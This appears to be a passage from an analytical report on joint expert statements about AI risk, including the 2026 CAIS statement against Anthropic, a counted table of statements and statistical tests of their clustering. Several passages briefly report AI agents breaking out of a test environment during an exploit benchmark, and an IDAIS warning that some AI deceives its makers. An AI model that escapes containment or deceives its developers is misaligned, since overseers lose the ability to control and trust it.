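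Pachocki and Clark had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but that was a letter for company employees, so the paper let them join the two scientists best known for warning about AI from outside the industry. Neither count includes it because it is a research paper. The next day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and signed the voluntary White House accord with six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

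## The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a joint statement against Anthropic, on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had signed the July letter less than four months earlier. In three sentences, the signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject what they called a "reckless attempt to amass power" for the supposed good of everyone.

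The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) clearly organised the statement, though it slightly played down its role at first. CAIS's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), its announcement that day, says CAIS "joined" a coalition in signing. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in CAIS's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that CAIS had led the statement. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to CAIS, though the site does not name whoever drafted the text.

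### Racing towards self-improving AI

The best evidence for the first charge is Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Mint reports that in the filing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and presented it as a possible competitive advantage. By September, Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions.

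*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), who signed the statement, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public while going "pedal to the metal" on self-improvement in private. The contrast between the warning and the boast is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company selling shares has to tell investors about both its risks and its advantages. It is more significant that Anthropic did not deny racing.

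Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Ten days after the statement came out, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought a "race to the top on safety", showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The spokesperson seems to have been answering critics in general and did not address the three charges individually.

This defence requires Anthropic to stay near the front, since rivals have little reason to copy a company that has fallen behind. Anthropic made the same point more bluntly after the White House accord in September, saying "you can't do safety from second place", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The argument is coherent, but it could justify almost any speed as long as somebody else is close behind, which is roughly what the signatories object to.

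### The February change to the Responsible Scaling Policy

The second charge is mainly about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Under the original policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without specified safeguards, so it might have had to stop while its competitors carried on.

Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in the third version of the policy, published in February 2026. Exame (2026) describes what replaced it:

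- Anthropic would consider delaying development if it was in the lead and judged that going further would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.
- It would publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.
- It would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

Anthropic justified the revision by saying that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards could set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, told *Time* that the revision was not a U-turn.

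CAIS had already answered this argument in an earlier newsletter, *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, which described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them again. The new condition illustrates the problem. If every company adopted it, only the one in front would ever have to consider a delay, and a company unsure of its lead could always keep going. Anthropic could correctly reply that its old promise did nothing to stop the others.

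Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought Anthropic's safety policy had been less valuable to begin with. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic had focused too much on future catastrophes since its first policy and too little on harm from existing systems.

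The signatories' claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is hard to defend, since the company published the new policy and Kaplan discussed it with a major magazine. Their complaint about safety branding is stronger. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited the same policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. City AM told readers that the policy sets out when to slow development, but few of them would have known that Anthropic had removed its firmest promise to do so seven months earlier.

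Amodei gave a broader defence that autumn in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who had published a list of grievances against the company. Amodei listed decisions that had been costly for Anthropic, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering out dangerous biology, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and standing up to the defence department. Mowshowitz agreed that they were costly and did not think any of them was a "nefarious scheme", though he thought other considerations had forced several of them. The decisions are good evidence that Anthropic takes some safety measures at its own expense, but they do not restore its promise to pause.

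### What counts as self-serving regulation?

To support the third charge, CAIS cited Anthropic's resistance to California's SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and a bill called the AEGIS Act. It also accused the company of privately favouring federal rules that would override state laws.

Exame found the record more mixed. Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047 and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally endorsing it. In 2025 it publicly supported SB 53, a narrower California law. CAIS interprets this as a company backing rules it can already meet and resisting those that would limit its plans. The record would also fit a company that simply preferred lighter regulation, so it doesn't show which motive Anthropic had.

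A leaked draft of a federal bill, which Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices, gave critics something more concrete to object to. The bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, but it would also have overridden parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state AI safety laws only narrowly, and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the draft so that states kept a larger role. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft contained no such standard.

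The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that experts thought both companies were trying to set the terms of their own oversight before selling shares. Anthropic told the AP that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which is true, but the dispute is about what kind of regulation there should be.

The signatories also disagreed about what was wrong with the regulation Anthropic wanted. CAIS thought the rules were too weak. Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos" and founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, feared that Anthropic would use regulation to lock other companies into safety requirements (Dellinger 2026, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*). Both could sign a sentence about "self-serving regulation" because it does not specify whether the regulation is too strict or too lax.

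### The coalition

A copy of the website from launch day lists 92 people. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart (economics) and Sheldon Glashow (physics), the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI. Tegmark's name comes directly after Verdon's. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's xAI, also signed. The list also includes about a dozen mathematicians (three of them Fields Medalists), two novelists, and the head of the Authors Guild, which has been in dispute with AI companies over training on books.

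*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks of CAIS as saying, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything." Dellinger thought they could all sign because CAIS had kept the wording vague, and he suspected some of them of mixed motives. Verdon had blamed Anthropic, without public evidence, for the removal of Nvidia's chief executive. The title borrows Musk's favourite insult for Anthropic, though Musk did not sign and his company SpaceX was renting a data centre to Anthropic. Babuschkin's link to a competitor, xAI, is weaker than it looks because he left in August 2025.

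The statement belongs in both counts. Pearl and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, were launch signatories, and news outlets on several continents covered it. But Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all signed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence, are not on the launch list. It is unclear whether CAIS asked them. None of the 92 launch signatories gave a frontier AI company as their current employer.

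The list grew quickly once the web form opened. The National reported at least 80 signatories at first, and Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 by Thursday evening. By 24 November there were more than 1,000, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

### Who declined, and did money keep them quiet?

Nathan Lambert, the founder of Trillium Labs and an advocate of open-weights models, gave the clearest public refusal to sign. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was "power seeking" but found the statement "too strong for my taste".

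Hendrycks wrote on Twitter that "numerous AI safety groups" had privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign it "without risking relationships or future funding". In his view, Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable".

This claim comes from the organiser, Hendrycks, who named neither the groups nor their funders. He also had an interest in making it, since it lets him present missing signatures as evidence for his case. Exame repeated the claim but cited Gizmodo, which had quoted his posts, so its report does not independently confirm it.

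The mechanism is still plausible. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, the movement whose donors have long funded work on AI risk. The share sale made some of these people far richer. A small non-profit could reasonably expect some of its future donors to be Anthropic shareholders, and might avoid offending them even if nobody had made a threat.

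Other evidence suggests that any such capture is far from complete. The leaders of FLI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and several PauseAI groups signed. METR, which evaluates AI models, publicly questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, although it agreed the risk was low. Steven Adler, who helped organise the July letter and is not on the launch list, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

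Some people may also not have signed because they disagreed with the statement. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an opinion piece, divides those who fear AI into two camps and is hostile to both. One camp wants Anthropic to win the race because it trusts Anthropic's rivals even less, and the other wants to stop the race altogether. The first camp would have no reason to sign. Disagreement cannot explain why the groups that Hendrycks says agreed with him didn't sign, but it could explain why many others didn't. If he is right about those groups, the list of signatories understates how widely people in AI safety shared the criticism.

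### Why Anthropic, and why that week?

Most of the earlier statements addressed governments or the whole industry. The AI researchers who asked Amazon in 2019 to stop selling facial recognition to the police singled out one company, but they objected to a product. The MisAnthropic signatories attacked Anthropic's reputation and made no specific request.

The signatories acknowledged in the preamble that Anthropic's rivals were in the same race, but said they singled it out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who signed, had made the case at greater length in an earlier essay, *Anthropic delenda est*. She wrote that Anthropic did the same harm as other AI companies and "its own unique harm", by persuading people that somebody could build superintelligence safely.

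Campaigns like this one could discourage other companies from talking about safety, since a company that says little about it has no safety reputation to attack. The signatories would presumably answer that an unreliable promise is worse than none. Gary Marcus, who signed, said his concerns were not limited to Anthropic.

The timing of this statement is much easier to explain than that of most earlier ones, because both CAIS's announcement and the signatories' preamble tied it to the share sale. Anthropic had filed its prospectus weeks in advance, and ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) shows that reporters knew when trading would start by the day the statement came out. CAIS could therefore recruit signatories towards a known date, as organisers had done before summits and UN meetings.

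The sale explains why the statement came out that week, but the grievances in it were older. CAIS had criticised the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy soon after it happened, and the dispute over the federal bill was also some weeks old. CAIS could have published most of the statement in October. By waiting, it reached journalists who were already writing about Anthropic, when the company's reputation mattered most to investors. Protesters also timed their action to the sale. More than 100 gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the first day of trading to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

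### The result of the share sale

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its market value closed the first day at about $1.76 trillion, then fell closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, according to Nolan.

Neither the sale nor the later fall in the share price shows how investors reacted to the statement. Investors in a sale like this place their orders before the company sets its price, usually the evening before trading, so most had probably decided before they could read the statement. Anthropic was already considering a price of up to $85 a share, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and The National reported an expected price of $83. Nobody knows what the price would have been without the statement, and share prices moved for many other reasons in the following days.

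The signatories did not ask investors to do anything specific, although Tegmark separately urged investors to think twice. They complained that Anthropic used its reputation to win over employees and the public as well as investors. Any effect on recruitment or lawmakers' trust would take longer to appear than a change in the share price and would be harder to trace to one statement.

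## How often joint statements appear

Leading AI scientists or executives put their names to at least 24 joint statements on AI risk between January 2015 and early December 2026. Eighteen of them came out in or after March 2023. These 24 make up the narrow count. The broad count is less certain because it depends on how widely the press reported each statement. It is 26 if doubtful cases are included and 16 if they aren't.

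An asterisk in the table means that press coverage may have been too thin for the broad count.

| Statement | Launch | Organiser | Names at launch | Request or warning | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter | 11 Jan 2015 | FLI | over 70 | More research on safe AI | Narrow |
| Autonomous weapons letter | 28 Jul 2015 | Walsh and Russell, with FLI | about 2,000 | Ban offensive autonomous weapons | Narrow |
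| Asilomar AI Principles | Jan 2017 | FLI | over 1,500 by 31 Jan | Follow 23 principles | Narrow |
| Founders' letter to the UN | 21 Aug 2017 | Walsh | 116 | Protect people from autonomous weapons | Narrow |
| Autonomous weapons pledge | 18 Jul 2018 | FLI, with Walsh | 2,400 | Refuse to build lethal autonomous weapons | Narrow |
| Letter to Amazon | Spring 2019 | Unclear | about 24 | Stop selling facial recognition to police | Narrow |
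| Pause letter | 29 Mar 2023 | FLI | over 1,100 | Pause the largest training runs | Narrow |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | CAIS | over 350 | Make extinction risk a priority | Narrow |
| AI treaty letter | Late Oct 2023 | Tolga Bilge | Unclear | Negotiate a safety treaty | Narrow* |
| IDAIS, Ditchley | 31 Oct 2023 | IDAIS | 19 | Register and audit powerful models | Narrow* |
| Mozilla's statement | 31 Oct or 1 Nov 2023 | Mozilla | Unclear | Keep AI open to scrutiny | Narrow* |
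| IDAIS, Beijing | Mar 2024 | IDAIS | 24 | Adopt five red lines | Narrow* |
| Right to Warn | 4 Jun 2024 | Probably the signatories | 13, plus 3 endorsers | Protect whistleblowers | Narrow |
| SB 1047 employee letter | 9 Sep 2024 | Unclear | about 120 | Sign the California bill | Narrow |
| IDAIS, Venice | Sep 2024 | IDAIS | Unclear | Prepare for emergencies | Narrow* |
| Manhattan Declaration | 22 Sep 2024 | Bengio and Nelson | 21 | Cooperate on AI science | Narrow* |
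| IDAIS, Shanghai | 25 Jul 2025 | IDAIS | Unclear | Some AI deceives its makers | Narrow* |
| Call for AI Red Lines | 22 Sep 2025 | Three non-profits and research centres | over 200 | Agree international limits | Narrow |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 Oct 2025 | FLI | 700 to just over 1,000 | Prohibit superintelligence for now | Narrow |
| We Will Not Be Divided | 26 Feb 2026 | Outsiders | over 200 | Refuse two military uses | Broad only |
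| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 4 Mar 2026 | FLI | Mostly organisations | Keep humans in control | Narrow* |
| IDAIS, London | Late spring 2026 | IDAIS | Unclear | AI will spread hacking skills | Narrow* |
| Nobel laureates' declaration | Mid-Jul 2026 | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | Unclear | End the AI and nuclear arms races | Broad only* |
| Pacing the Frontier | 28 Jul 2026 | Two non-profits helped | 1,134 | Develop tools to slow AI | Narrow |
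| Containment letter | 13 Oct 2026 | Unclear | about 400 | Keep hacking-capable AI offline | Narrow |
| MisAnthropic Statement | 18 Nov 2026 | CAIS | 92 | Anthropic is not a safe company | Narrow |

The dates in the table are when each text became public, since the dates on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website are unreliable. For example, it lists the Pro-Human declaration 20 days late and the 2018 weapons pledge six weeks early. Some dates in the table are approximate, but only the letter to Amazon could plausibly belong in a different quarter. Moving it would not affect the results below, because no other statement came out in either quarter.

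### Three less familiar statements

About 400 scientists from 34 countries published the containment letter on 13 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They asked developers to "air-gap" models capable of cyberattacks (cut them off from outside networks) until there are safer ways to connect them. They also wanted an international body to set standards for containing such models, keep a registry of failures and eventually make that registry public. Six companies had signed the White House accord in September, but the scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

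Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. Toby Walsh, who had organised the early weapons letters, signed too. Yann LeCun, who considers the recent breaches engineering failures rather than evidence of existential risk, did not. The signatories partly agreed with him, calling some of the breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

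It is unclear who organised the letter. The Russian article *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) quotes a University of Toronto professor on why the signatories wrote it, which suggests he was involved. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reported 406 names on the list the day after the launch, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reported 499 five days later.

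The AI treaty letter came out just before the Bletchley Park summit, bringing the number of texts published around that meeting to at least five. Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster, led it, and Bengio signed it. According to Новая общественная газета's *Эксперты разворачивают международную дискуссию вокруг международного договора по безопасности ИИ*, the signatories wanted a global cap on the computing power used to train any model, a shared safety laboratory modelled on CERN, and a commission to check compliance.

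The Nobel laureates' declaration followed a meeting at the Vatican in July 2026. Laureates, scientists and religious leaders warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was eroding human control over existential decisions (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*). *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Dumont, 2026) names the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War as the organiser. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the news agency Inter Press Service covered the declaration, but two outlets are barely "several", so it is doubtful whether it belongs in the broad count.

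### Counts per year and gaps

| Year | Narrow count | Broad count, doubtful cases in | Broad count, doubtful cases out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2016 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2025 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026, to early December | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 16 |

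On the narrow count, an average of 0.75 statements a year appeared from 2015 to 2022. Five appeared in 2023, an average of four a year in 2024 and 2025, and five in the first eleven months of 2026. The rate clearly rose in 2023 and has stayed roughly level since.

The broad count seems to show a second rise in 2026, from four statements a year to seven including the doubtful cases, or from two to four excluding them. Neither rise is large enough to rule out chance. If the true rate were still four a year, seven or more statements would appear in about one year in nine, and at a rate of two a year, four or more would appear in about one year in seven.

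The median gap between consecutive narrow-count statements is about three months. The longest gap lasted almost four years, from the letter to Amazon in spring 2019 to the pause letter. Since the pause letter, the median gap has been a little over two months, and the longest about ten months, from the Manhattan Declaration in September 2024 to the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai. One overlooked letter from early 2025 could halve that ten-month gap.

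### Do statements come in clusters?

Events are clustered when they bunch together in time more than independent events at a constant rate would. One way to test for this is to count the statements in each quarter and divide the variance of those counts by their mean.

Independent events give a ratio of variance to mean near 1. If each day in a 91-day quarter has the same small chance *p* of a statement, whatever happened on other days, the mean number of statements per quarter is 91*p*. The variance of a sum of independent yes-or-no events like these is 91*p*(1 − *p*), so the ratio is 1 − *p*. At two statements a year, *p* is about 0.0055 and the ratio is about 0.99.

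Bunching raises the ratio of variance to mean. If a second statement appeared on the same day as each existing one, every quarterly count would double. The mean would double and the variance would quadruple, doubling the ratio to about 2. If exactly one statement appeared every quarter, the variance and the ratio would both be zero.

The narrow count includes 24 statements over the 48 quarters from the start of 2015 to the end of 2026, a mean of 0.5 per quarter.

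| Statements in the quarter | Number of quarters | Squared distance from 0.5 | Quarters × squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| Total | 48 | | 28 |

The variance is 28 ÷ 47, or about 0.60. The divisor is one less than the number of quarters because the mean is calculated from the same data. Dividing the variance by 0.5 gives a ratio of about 1.19.

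A ratio of 1.19 is weak evidence of clustering. If statements appeared independently and at a constant rate, the ratio over 48 quarters would typically vary by about 0.2 in either direction, and it would be 1.19 or higher about one time in six.

The rate changed in 2023, but quarterly counts don't show the change well because most quarters contain no statement or only one. Yearly counts show it better. Their mean is 2 and their variance is 4.18, a variance-to-mean ratio of 2.09. A constant rate would produce a ratio that high less than 2 percent of the time.

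Comparing the two periods is a more direct check. The years since 2023 make up a third of the time since 2015 but contain 18 of the 24 statements. If the rate were constant, the chance of a split this lopsided would be about 1 in 28,000. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because anyone who had already seen the counts would choose 2023 as the dividing line. Even so, a constant rate is not believable.

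The quarterly ratio for the years since 2023 is 0.81, so there is no sign of clustering beyond the higher rate in those years. But with only 16 quarters, chance alone could easily produce a ratio anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7, so moderate clustering could go undetected. The quarterly method also ignores timing within a quarter. Three statements came out within days of each other before the Bletchley Park summit, and the ratio would be the same if they had been spread evenly from October to December.

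The statements are not really independent either. *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* (Jackson, 2025) lists Bengio among the signatories of the red lines call, and he signed or endorsed 14 of the 18 statements issued since 2023 when they launched. Much of the narrow count therefore reflects how often organisers approach him and how often he agrees. If he became more selective or joined a government, the count might fall even if nobody was less worried about AI.

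### How the result changes with the rule

Every version in the next table has six statements before 2023. The later counts and the clustering ratio vary a good deal.

| Version | Total | 2023 | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 24 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1.19 |
| Narrow count with FLI's website dates | 24 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1.45 |
| Narrow count without IDAIS | 19 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.94 |
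| Narrow count plus three research papers | 27 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 1.51 |
| Broad count, doubtful cases in | 26 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 1.25 |
| Broad count, doubtful cases out | 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.81 |

The dates on FLI's website put the Asilomar principles in the same quarter as the founders' letter of 2017, and the superintelligence statement in the same quarter as the red lines call. Using them raises the ratio to 1.45, which independent events at a constant rate would reach only about 2 percent of the time. A forecaster who copied those dates would find strong evidence of clustering, mostly because of when FLI created its web pages.

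Counting the three research papers has a similar effect. In one, from July 2025, about 40 researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged developers to preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before giving an answer. Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper without being authors, much as Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the Right to Warn letter. Those endorsements put Right to Warn in the narrow count, so the only reason to leave this text out is that it is a paper. The other two are the paper Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published before Bletchley Park and the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion. All three came out in quarters that already had at least one statement, which is why the ratio jumps.

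Neither count includes the cyberdefence call of 27 August 2026, because organisations signed it rather than individuals, though it is a warning about AI risk and mostly not a pledge. OpenAI led the call, according to The Information, and more than 100 companies and other organisations signed it. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and asked governments to share intelligence and fund defences (The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026)).

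The Pro-Human declaration is hard to distinguish from the company letters, since most of its endorsers were organisations too. It is counted because Bengio endorsed it personally. A reader who finds that distinction too weak could either drop the declaration, which lowers the narrow count for 2026 from five to four, or admit letters signed by companies. Adding the cyberdefence call and July's open-weights letter would raise the broad count for 2026 from seven to nine, and it could keep growing because companies issue such texts often. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* mentions another in early December, in which eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid change to encryption that quantum computers cannot break.

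Government texts are easier to exclude. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) came out eight days before the MisAnthropic Statement, but it is a diplomatic document.

People can also sign a statement long after its launch. Bill Gates's name was on the extinction statement by 2024, and *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,376 signatures by early August 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*. News that a famous person has signed late can be mistaken for news of a new statement. The clearest case of a text published twice is the Bletchley Park paper, which *Science* printed with one extra author in May 2024. Counting it again would bring the total that includes papers to 28 and the ratio for that total to 1.52.

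Whether to count two more letters depends on their subject. The broad count excludes the British Computer Society's 2023 letter because its signatories denied the main risk instead of warning about it. It also excludes a February 2024 letter from the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former leaders, because AI was only one of its four subjects, alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Including both could add one statement to 2023 and one to 2024.

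### Statements missing from the table

The table is biased towards texts that English-language media reported. More than 150 German professors signed an appeal for red lines and binding safety standards, organised by the campaign group PauseAI for the AI summit in February 2026. We found it only because Berliner Zeitung mentioned it months later in an article about superintelligence. It may well meet the broad rule, and similar statements probably exist in Chinese, French or Japanese. An English statement with famous signatories is hard to miss. Greek, Russian and Arabic outlets all covered the containment letter within a week, for example.

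Statements about a single harm, company or law are also easy to overlook, because their titles may not mention AI risk in general. The broad count could include the actors' letter supporting SB 1047 and the economists' appeal that one of Mowshowitz's readers praised in summer 2026. Such letters have probably become more common as AI has spread into more areas of life.

If the narrow count has missed just four statements from 2024 and 2025, the rate for those two years would be six a year rather than four, and 2026 would look quieter than the years before it. The increase between 2022 and 2023 is much more secure, because the count would have to be missing 26 statements by famous scientists or executives for the 2015 to 2022 rate to reach even four a year.

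The record of early years is probably less complete than that of recent ones. Far fewer journalists wrote about AI in 2016 than in 2026, so a comparable letter was less likely to be widely reported then or to turn up in a search today. This affects the broad count most, because wide coverage is its only criterion. Some of the apparent growth in statements is therefore due to increased reporting.

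Failed attempts are even less likely to be publicly documented. Alex Turner's account of his own in February 2026 is unusual, because most organisers have no reason to publicise a letter that no prominent person would sign.

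## What prompts joint statements: the cases compared

A new AI model, an accident or a summit can lead an organiser to start drafting a joint statement, persuade people to sign it, or only determine the day it is published, but one event rarely does all three. Reporters still tend to treat the event as the cause when a statement appears soon after it.

The Hugging Face breach probably persuaded many people to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter by AI company employees, but the drafting seems to have begun before the breach. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) goes further, calling the breach almost certainly the major catalyst for the letter.

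Several events contributed in different ways to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, the best-known scientists' warning of the last century. An American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in March 1954 alarmed the philosopher Bertrand Russell. He wrote to Albert Einstein the following February, and Einstein's agreement made it easier to approach other scientists. Russell released the manifesto on 9 July 1955, nine days before the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva. Someone who looked for a cause only in the weeks before publication would identify the summit but overlook the bomb test 16 months earlier.

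### The causes side by side

The table covers 24 of the 26 statements in the broad count. It leaves out the 2019 letter to Amazon and the Nobel laureates' declaration because too little is known about how they came about. "Drafting" means that a cause helped to start the work, "names" that it helped to bring in signatories, and "date" that it helped to determine when the statement was released. A question mark means the evidence is weak. A request is bold if it would stop or forbid something that companies or governments want to do.

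| Statement | Release or incident | Competition | Scheduled event | Earlier statement | Organiser's capacity | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, Asilomar principles | – | – | drafting, date | – | FLI, run by volunteers at first | Mild |
| Three weapons statements, 2015–2018 | – | drafting? | date | drafting? | Walsh, with FLI's help | Mostly bold |
| Pause letter | names | drafting | – | – | FLI, with a network of experts | Bold |
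| Extinction statement | – | – | – | names | CAIS, with one sentence to circulate | None |
| AI treaty letter, first IDAIS statement | – | – | date | – | One forecaster; four senior scientists | Bold |
| Mozilla's statement | – | – | date? | drafting? | Large non-profit | Mild |
| Four later IDAIS statements | drafting? (London) | – | drafting, date | – | Regular meetings | Moderate to bold |
| Right to Warn | date? | drafting? | – | – | A few current and former employees | Moderate |
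| SB 1047 employee letter | – | – | drafting, date | – | Unclear | Moderate |
| Manhattan Declaration, Red Lines call | – | – | date | – | Two academics; three organisations | Mild; moderate |
| Statement on Superintelligence | – | drafting? | – | – | FLI, with its own poll | Bold |
| We Will Not Be Divided | – | drafting, names | drafting, date | – | A few outsiders | Narrow |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | – | – | drafting, date | drafting | FLI, with about 90 invited leaders | Bold |
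| *Pacing the Frontier* | names | drafting | date? | drafting (a company's paper) | Two non-profits, with some help from OpenAI | Mild |
| Containment letter | drafting, names | – | – | – | Unclear | Bold |
| MisAnthropic Statement | – | drafting | date | – | CAIS | None, but a harsh accusation |

Releases and incidents plausibly helped prompt only five of the 24 statements. For Right to Warn, the event was a news report about OpenAI's contracts rather than anything an AI system did. Meetings and deadlines matter far more often, but they mostly affect when a statement is published.

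### Triggers that came too late

An event can have started a statement only if it happened before the organiser began work. For example, the first atomic bomb test, on 16 July 1945, did not start Leo Szilárd's petition. The final version is dated 17 July, but he had already circulated a version dated 3 July. The petition and the Franck Report of the same year, both written by scientists on the bomb project, argued against using the bomb on Japan without a warning or demonstration. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, presented both texts as relevant to the pause letter two days after it came out.

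GPT-4's release probably came too late to prompt the pause letter, because by Struckman and Kupiec's account FLI was probably already recruiting signatories. It is less clear whether OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure came too late to prompt *Pacing the Frontier*, because it came seven days before the statement and people can organise quickly when they have to. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a demand for Sam Altman's return within three days of his dismissal. They worked for one company and agreed on a simple demand. Recruiting people from rival companies to sign a text about international coordination should take longer, though outsiders signed up employees of two rivals to "We Will Not Be Divided" within days.

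Members of Congress also acted quickly after the breach. Two days after the disclosure, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an AI bill called the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu introduced his "kill switch" bill. But Wang describes Obernolte's bill as an amended version, so much of the text presumably existed already, as is often the case when a response to an incident comes quickly.

Wang also calls the campaign around the July letter "premeditated" and accuses its organisers of exploiting the breach. They could have done both, but if they planned the letter before the breach, the breach did not start it. The companies' endorsements also suggest that it didn't, since neither company mentioned the breach in the remarks quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

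The breach is much better supported as a reason for signing. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who signed, introduced the letter in his newsletter with "After the warning shots come the pleas". According to Mowshowitz, Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote that "recent events" had shown the need to put more resources into alignment. Dawn Song of Meta cited ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agents were taking that test when they broke out.

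Other signatories described a gradual build-up. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities and still found the recent pace "a shock". Axios traces the mood back to 7 April, 16 weeks before the letter, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

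The containment letter of October 2026 is the clearest case of incidents prompting a joint statement, because its signatories asked for a remedy to the breaches themselves. It came out 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so anyone who checks only the two weeks after an incident would miss a letter like this.

### Meetings, deadlines and accidental dates

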